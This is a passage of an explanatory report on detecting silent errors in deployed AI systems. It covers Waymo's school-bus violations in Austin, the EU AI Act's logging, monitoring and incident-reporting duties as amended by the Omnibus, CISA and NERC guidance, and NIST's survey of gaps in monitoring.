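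The only way to test all of this is to keep counting violations after release. In Austin, violations fell from 19 in about 12 and a half weeks to four in the roughly seven school weeks between 17 November and 23 January, or from 1.5 a week to 0.6. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that four or fewer of the 23 violations would occur in the later period. The fix, or something else that changed at the time, probably helped. But with only four violations, the new rate could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to nearly 1.5 a week.

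A quiet period is easier to interpret if the company decides beforehand how long it has to last. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, two weeks without a violation would happen by chance only 5% of the time, so two quiet weeks are fairly good evidence of some improvement. To show that the rate has fallen by nine-tenths, to 0.15 a week, takes

*T* = 3/0.15 = 20 weeks

Austin had about that many school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026. If Waymo really had no violations in that time, that is good evidence of a large improvement. The evidence is weaker if the police missed some violations or if Waymo's cars met fewer buses, for instance because the company changed their routes.

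Waymo and the district could remove the second doubt by combining their records. The buses' systems could log when and where each stop arm goes out, and software could match those logs to Waymo's records of where its cars were. The match would list every encounter, with or without a violation, which would give the violation rate per stopped bus before and after each update. It would also show violations that the cameras missed. The district would not need to see passengers' trips, because Waymo could run the match itself and let an auditor check a sample.

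The analysis should also count violations by cause. If a fix removes every violation due to the wrong prediction but remote assistants start to make more mistakes, the total may not change, and a manager might wrongly discard a good fix. With separate counts, the team can see that the software needs no further work and that the assistants need a clearer picture or better instructions. The total still matters most for the children's safety, so a company should not declare the problem solved after removing only one cause.

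After each software release, some of the earlier evidence no longer applies. Waymo's cars already had the feature that makes room for buses before August 2025, but it did not cause this fault until engineers changed how the cars predict other vehicles' behaviour. A company therefore has to rerun the recorded school-bus cases before every release, even one that seems unrelated to buses, and start a new count of encounters afterwards.

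## What European law and official guidance ask operators to monitor

US companies must file a crash report only after a collision, so the reports can't reveal an error that has hurt nobody yet. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires more of vendors and operators of AI systems it classes as high-risk. They must keep logs, monitor the systems for as long as they are in use, and report serious incidents. But most of these duties do not apply yet, and they will probably never apply to many AI systems in infrastructure.

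The Act calls the vendor of a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". A utility that builds a model for its own use is both. The Act also binds vendors outside Europe that sell AI systems in the EU, as the law firm Osborne Clarke explains in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Omnibus, amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026.

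### Which systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists safety components in six areas of critical infrastructure, by the count of the law firm Addleshaw Goddard: digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Since the Omnibus, a component can qualify in either of two ways:

- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
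- Its failure or malfunction would endanger people's health and safety or property.

Software that only improves performance, efficiency or convenience is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts but does not bind them, adds that a safety component directly protects infrastructure or people and is not needed for the infrastructure to function. Its examples are systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

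A data-centre controller like Google's adjusts chillers and fans to save energy, so its purpose doesn't make it high-risk. It could still be high-risk if its failure would be dangerous, which depends on the equipment around it. If a separate local controller keeps temperatures within limits, and servers switch off before heat damages them, a failure wastes electricity or interrupts a service but is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the AI controller is probably not high-risk. If it were the only protection against overheating, it probably would be.

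An ordinary error in a day-ahead demand forecast costs money but endangers nobody, because the grid operator holds spare capacity and corrects its plan during the day. A very large error could contribute to a blackout, which would endanger people who rely on medical equipment at home. It is unclear whether this remote danger is enough to make the forecasting system a "safety component" under the EU AI Act. Recital 55 suggests that it isn't, because a grid needs a forecast to function and the forecast doesn't directly protect anything.

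| Other system | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that cuts off districts automatically in a power shortage | Probably | It protects the grid, and a mistake could cut power to a hospital |
| Model that warns of transformer fires | Probably | Its purpose is to prevent harm |
| Model that schedules routine pump repairs | Probably not | It saves money, and a spare pump can take over |
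| Electricity-theft model | Probably not | It recovers lost revenue |

Hospital and vehicle systems mostly come under other parts of the Act. A sepsis model that counts as a medical device can qualify as high-risk through EU product law, and the rules for automated cars come mainly from vehicle legislation.

The vendor determines a system's intended purpose, so it has a reason to describe the system as an efficiency tool. The test of what happens if the system fails limits this tactic, but it also means that good safeguards can take a system out of the Act. An operator with a reliable fallback may therefore have no legal duty to monitor the AI system, even if that system wastes energy for years.

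The European Commission has drafted guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and aren't high-risk. It says the examples are not exhaustive and may change. The draft appeared before the EU adopted the Omnibus, so some examples may not fit the new definition.

### What the logs have to contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and support monitoring by the vendor and the operator. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, the Act lists minimum contents, including the input data that led to a match. It has no such list for infrastructure, so a log with the time and value of each output might be enough, even without the sensor readings behind them. An engineer who later found a strange output in such a log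 could not tell whether the model or a sensor was at fault.

Under Article 19, the vendor must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the operator. Six months of logs are not enough to compare this January with last January, or to show when an error began if it has lasted longer than that.

Neither article expressly requires anyone to record what actually happened, such as the real water pressure or the condition of a transformer when a crew opened it. Without that record, operators can use a log to detect a broken data pipeline but not concept drift.

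### Monitoring by the operator and the vendor

Article 26 also requires the operator of a high-risk system to follow the vendor's instructions, give trained staff the authority to oversee the system, and make sure that any input data the operator controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. The operator must monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If it has reason to believe that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the vendor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. A large company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

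These duties depend heavily on the vendor's instructions. If the instructions tell staff only to check that the service is running, staff can follow them exactly and still miss a gradual decline in the system's performance. The duty to stop using a dangerous system is also hard to meet without an alternative. A waterworks that has dismissed the staff who adjusted its pumps by hand can't easily switch off the software that replaced them.

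Article 72 gives the vendor a broader duty to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including accuracy. The data can come from operators or other sources.

A vendor can detect some problems much sooner than any of its customers by combining their records. The utility in the earlier example needed four years to collect twenty transformer failures, but a vendor with ten such customers could collect as many in about five months. This works only if the utilities record failures in the same way and send the records to the vendor. Under the Act, operators must inform vendors "where relevant", so a contract that specifies which outcomes to send, and how often, would be safer.

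If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 of the Act also requires the vendor to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A theft model that learns from the inspections it triggered has this kind of feedback loop, but it is probably not high-risk. A peak-demand forecast can change demand even if the model does not continue to learn, so Article 15 would not cover that loop even if the forecast were high-risk.

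The Omnibus made it easier to look for some of these biases. In exceptional cases and under strict conditions, operators may now use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. This protects privacy, but staff can't then use the same records to check whether the bias has returned.

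### What the Omnibus postponed and loosened

The EU postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Original plan | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for critical infrastructure and other Annex III systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
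| Template for the vendor's monitoring plan | Binding, by 2 February 2026 | Voluntary, by 2 September 2027 |

Vendors still have to include a monitoring plan in their technical documentation, but they no longer have to follow a common template. A Council of the EU document presents this as more flexibility, and the European Union argues that vendors can now design monitoring that suits their own organisation. But regulators will find it harder to compare plans. A voluntary template is due only three months before the duties for infrastructure begin, which is too late for a vendor that needs a year of baseline data.

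Many existing systems will be exempt. If a vendor has lawfully sold or installed at least one unit of a model before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This gives vendors a reason not to update old designs, even though models that are never updated are the most exposed to drift. The recital on this exemption doesn't mention retraining, so it is unclear whether a model that retrains nightly on new data stays exempt. The Act is expected to take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), but existing systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030. Some municipal waterworks may benefit from this later deadline.

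It is also uncertain when vendors must start monitoring their systems and reporting incidents. The Omnibus postponed three sections of the Act, and Articles 72 and 73 are not in those sections or any other postponed part. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation, lists both articles as applicable since 2 August 2026 to AI in certain regulated products. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in a postponed section, so an authority might struggle to enforce the two articles before that section applies.

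The Omnibus also weakened the rule on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure, as best they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but don't have to guarantee any particular level. Operators of high-risk systems must still assign oversight to trained people.

National authorities will supervise AI in critical infrastructure. The EU's AI Office has taken over supervision of many AI systems whose vendor also built the underlying general-purpose model, but the Omnibus excludes those used in critical infrastructure. If a vendor's language model degrades at utilities in several countries at once, the national authorities will have to share information to recognise a common cause.

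### Would a silent error ever trigger a report?

Under Article 73, the vendor of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authorities. An operator that identifies one must immediately tell the vendor and then the authorities.

| What the incident led to | Latest date for the vendor's report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
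| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Usually 15 days |

The vendor must report sooner if it establishes that the AI system caused, or probably caused, the incident. It can send an incomplete report first and add the details later.

These deadlines run from the day the vendor or, in some cases, the operator becomes aware of the incident, so they do not limit how long detection can take. If a fault begins to cause harm in March and nobody recognises it until November, a report in mid-November can still be on time.

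An error that only wastes money or energy never has to be reported as a serious incident, however long it lasts. Suppose a model makes a water company pump 5% more than it needs to for three years. The company pays higher electricity bills and its pipes may wear out faster, but nobody is hurt and the supply continues. The company also doesn't have to report an error that could have become dangerous but did not, such as a fault that would have made a pressure monitor miss a burst main, in a year when no main burst.

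Even a large blackout might not fall under the two-day reporting deadline. Read literally, the rule covers only disruption that is both serious and irreversible, and engineers usually restore power within hours or days. A blackout that led to a death or serious harm would still have to be reported, but under the longer deadlines. In its planned guidance on incident reports, the Commission could interpret "irreversible" more broadly.

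Harm spread over many people is even harder to detect. If a high-risk hospital model missed slightly more cases of an illness each month, some patients might die who would otherwise have lived. Each death could count as a serious incident, because the Act includes indirect harm. But nobody could tell from a single death that the model was responsible, so someone would have to compare hundreds of cases before anyone had a reason to report.

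The operator's duty to act on a risk is more useful here because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. An engineer who discovers that the pressure monitor can't detect a burst main has to tell the vendor and the authorities. But someone has to discover the problem first, and that depends on the routine monitoring under Articles 26 and 72, which is the part the Act is least specific about.

### The CISA principles

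The voluntary guidance that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 covers more systems than the Act and gives more practical detail. It applies to machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, whether or not their failure would be dangerous.

CISA's advice on logs is stricter than Article 12 of the EU AI Act. In its example of a system that recommends maintenance, the operator logs all operating data, including the time, inputs and outputs. CISA also wants logs to identify the AI system separately from human users and other machines. If a valve closes unexpectedly, staff can then see whether a colleague, an ordinary control program or the AI system closed it.

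The agencies also advise operators to define safe limits for equipment, a known good state to which they can restore it, and thresholds at which the AI system hands over to conventional automation or manual control. The guidance gives no figures, and a sensible threshold depends on how good the fallback is. Suppose a demand model's error normally averages 1.5%, and that of a simple rule based on last week's demand averages 3%. If the operator switches to the simple rule whenever the model's error exceeds 2%, it will often replace a poor forecast with a worse one. The operator should calculate both forecasts every day and switch when the simple rule has done better for long enough that chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If a safety limit is breached, the operator should switch to the fallback immediately.

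In the maintenance example, software checks the model's downtime predictions for unusual values, and staff see the results on their normal control-room screens. This should catch a fault that makes the model predict 400 hours of downtime instead of 40, but it would miss concept drift. The example also has security staff regularly try to attack the system, but it doesn't include comparing the model's predictions with what crews find when they open a machine.

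CISA's fictional plan for a generator model sets operational targets of 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in overall equipment effectiveness. Such targets are hard to interpret for a small fleet. If a company's generators fail eight times a year on average, and each failure causes about the same downtime, a model that had no effect would appear to meet the downtime target by chance in about three years out of ten. The company would need several years of data or a larger fleet to tell whether the model was reducing downtime.

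The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models can invent plausible but false information. Operators could still use them to search documents or summarise requests. The distinction is less clear when staff rely on a summary to make a safety decision. If a language model leaves a warning out of its summary of a maintenance report and an engineer then approves the work, the model has largely determined the decision, even though the engineer formally made it.

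The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. They recommend training staff to check the AI's outputs against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or what they can see and hear. Staff at a power station could practise their manual skills by running it without the AI system for one shift a month.

Finally, the agencies advise operators to demand contracts that list a product's AI features, let the operator switch them off, and require the vendor to disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice. If a language model runs on the vendor's servers, the disclosure clause may be the operator's only way to learn of a fault before its own staff notice bad answers.

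### Other guidance, and one binding rule

NERC's 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations discusses AI as a support for control-room staff and is also only advisory. NIST, the US standards institute, is planning a critical-infrastructure profile to accompany its voluntary general framework for managing AI risks. In 2025, Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to consider safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and to have clear governance and competent staff. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but existing licence conditions still apply to companies that use AI.

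The North American grid standard TOP-010 is much narrower but binding. It requires control rooms to have a monitor that notifies staff when the software that processes their alarms has failed. FirstEnergy's staff did not get this warning in 2003. NERC's explanation of the standard gives a "heartbeat" signal as one way to meet the requirement, and adds that a stalled alarm processor should not also stop the monitor. The standard also requires procedures for judging the quality of real-time data and showing staff the result.

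TOP-010 took effect in 2018, nearly 15 years after the blackout. Complying with it would not reveal a demand forecast that is slowly getting worse, because the alarm processor would be working normally. But it is a useful model for a rule on AI because it specifies what staff must find out and lets the company choose how, so the rule would still apply if a control room replaced all its software.

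### How NIST studied monitoring and what it found missing

*AI 800-4*, a NIST report by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest official survey of why such rules are hard to write. The researchers began with 23 papers and expanded the list to 87. They also held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. The report gives a total of more than 250 participants, but these figures add up to 216. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring, including checks on whether a system works as intended and whether it is secure.

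The report describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. Its quotations come from notes because the workshops were not recorded. It focuses on generative AI, and the Department of Energy isn't on its list of participating federal agencies, so its findings may apply better to a utility's language model than to its demand forecasting.

The first gap is a lack of trusted methods and tools. Participants didn't know which commercial monitoring products anyone had assessed, and they were often unsure what to measure. Some said teams calculate their measures differently for each use, which makes it hard to build common tools. Customers also may not want to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

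Companies also share little information about incidents. Existing databases use different criteria and rely heavily on news coverage, so they are likely to miss errors that no journalist hears about. Participants were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security flaw. Companies have little incentive to report either, because reporting can expose them to legal claims or reveal trade secrets. A grid operator may therefore be looking for a fault that another utility has already found.

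The third gap is in research on feedback between people and AI systems. One workshop participant asked how to document how people change their behaviour as they use a system. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them. In a control room, staff might learn to ignore a tool's warnings or phrase their questions to get the answer they expect, and a test of the model alone would not detect either change.

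The report also leaves open a participant's question about responsibility: "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The AI Act partly settles this for high-risk systems by dividing duties between vendor and operator. Where the Act does not apply, the two have to settle it in their contract.

### Binding rules without fixed methods

The main argument for binding rules is that an operator pays for monitoring while other people bear much of the harm from an undetected error. When all companies have the same duty to monitor, those that search carefully and so have more faults to disclose are also at less of a disadvantage. Voluntary advice has a poor record in the energy sector. Years after investigators explained why solar plants had shut down in California, similar failures were still occurring elsewhere. By contrast, mandatory crash reports gave US regulators hundreds of Autopilot crashes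 to study.

There is also a strong case against prescribing monitoring methods now. *AI 800-4* cites a warning by Manheim and colleagues that "standards produced today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". Infrastructure changes more slowly than language models, but its monitoring methods are no more settled. If a regulator had required utilities in 2019 to test their temperature and calendar data for drift, they could have complied and still had no warning from those tests when the lockdowns began. Once a test is compulsory, managers may also spend their budget on passing it instead of looking for errors it can't detect. Small waterworks would find this hardest to avoid because they have few staff to do more than the minimum.

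These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can be binding without prescribing a statistical test. A regulator could require each monitoring plan to state the smallest error the monitor will detect and how quickly. A vendor might promise to detect a 2% bias in midday forecasts within 30 days. An auditor could test this by adding 2% to a copy of past midday forecasts, running the monitor on the altered copy and counting the days until the right person receives an alert. The vendor could use any method that passes, and replace it when a better one appears.

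Vendors might respond by promising very little. To discourage this, the regulator could publish the promised figures so that operators can compare products before they buy. This would not work for every system. Where a model predicts rare failures, an honest vendor might have to state that its plan needs four years to detect a serious decline. An operator that knows this before buying can at least inspect more machines, pool its records with other companies, or keep its old maintenance schedule.

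The Commission could include such figures in the template it must issue by September 2027, though vendors would be free to ignore them. Most demand forecasts and cooling controllers would still fall outside the Act. An energy regulator could set the same requirement for those systems through licence conditions, or an operator could write it into the purchase contract.
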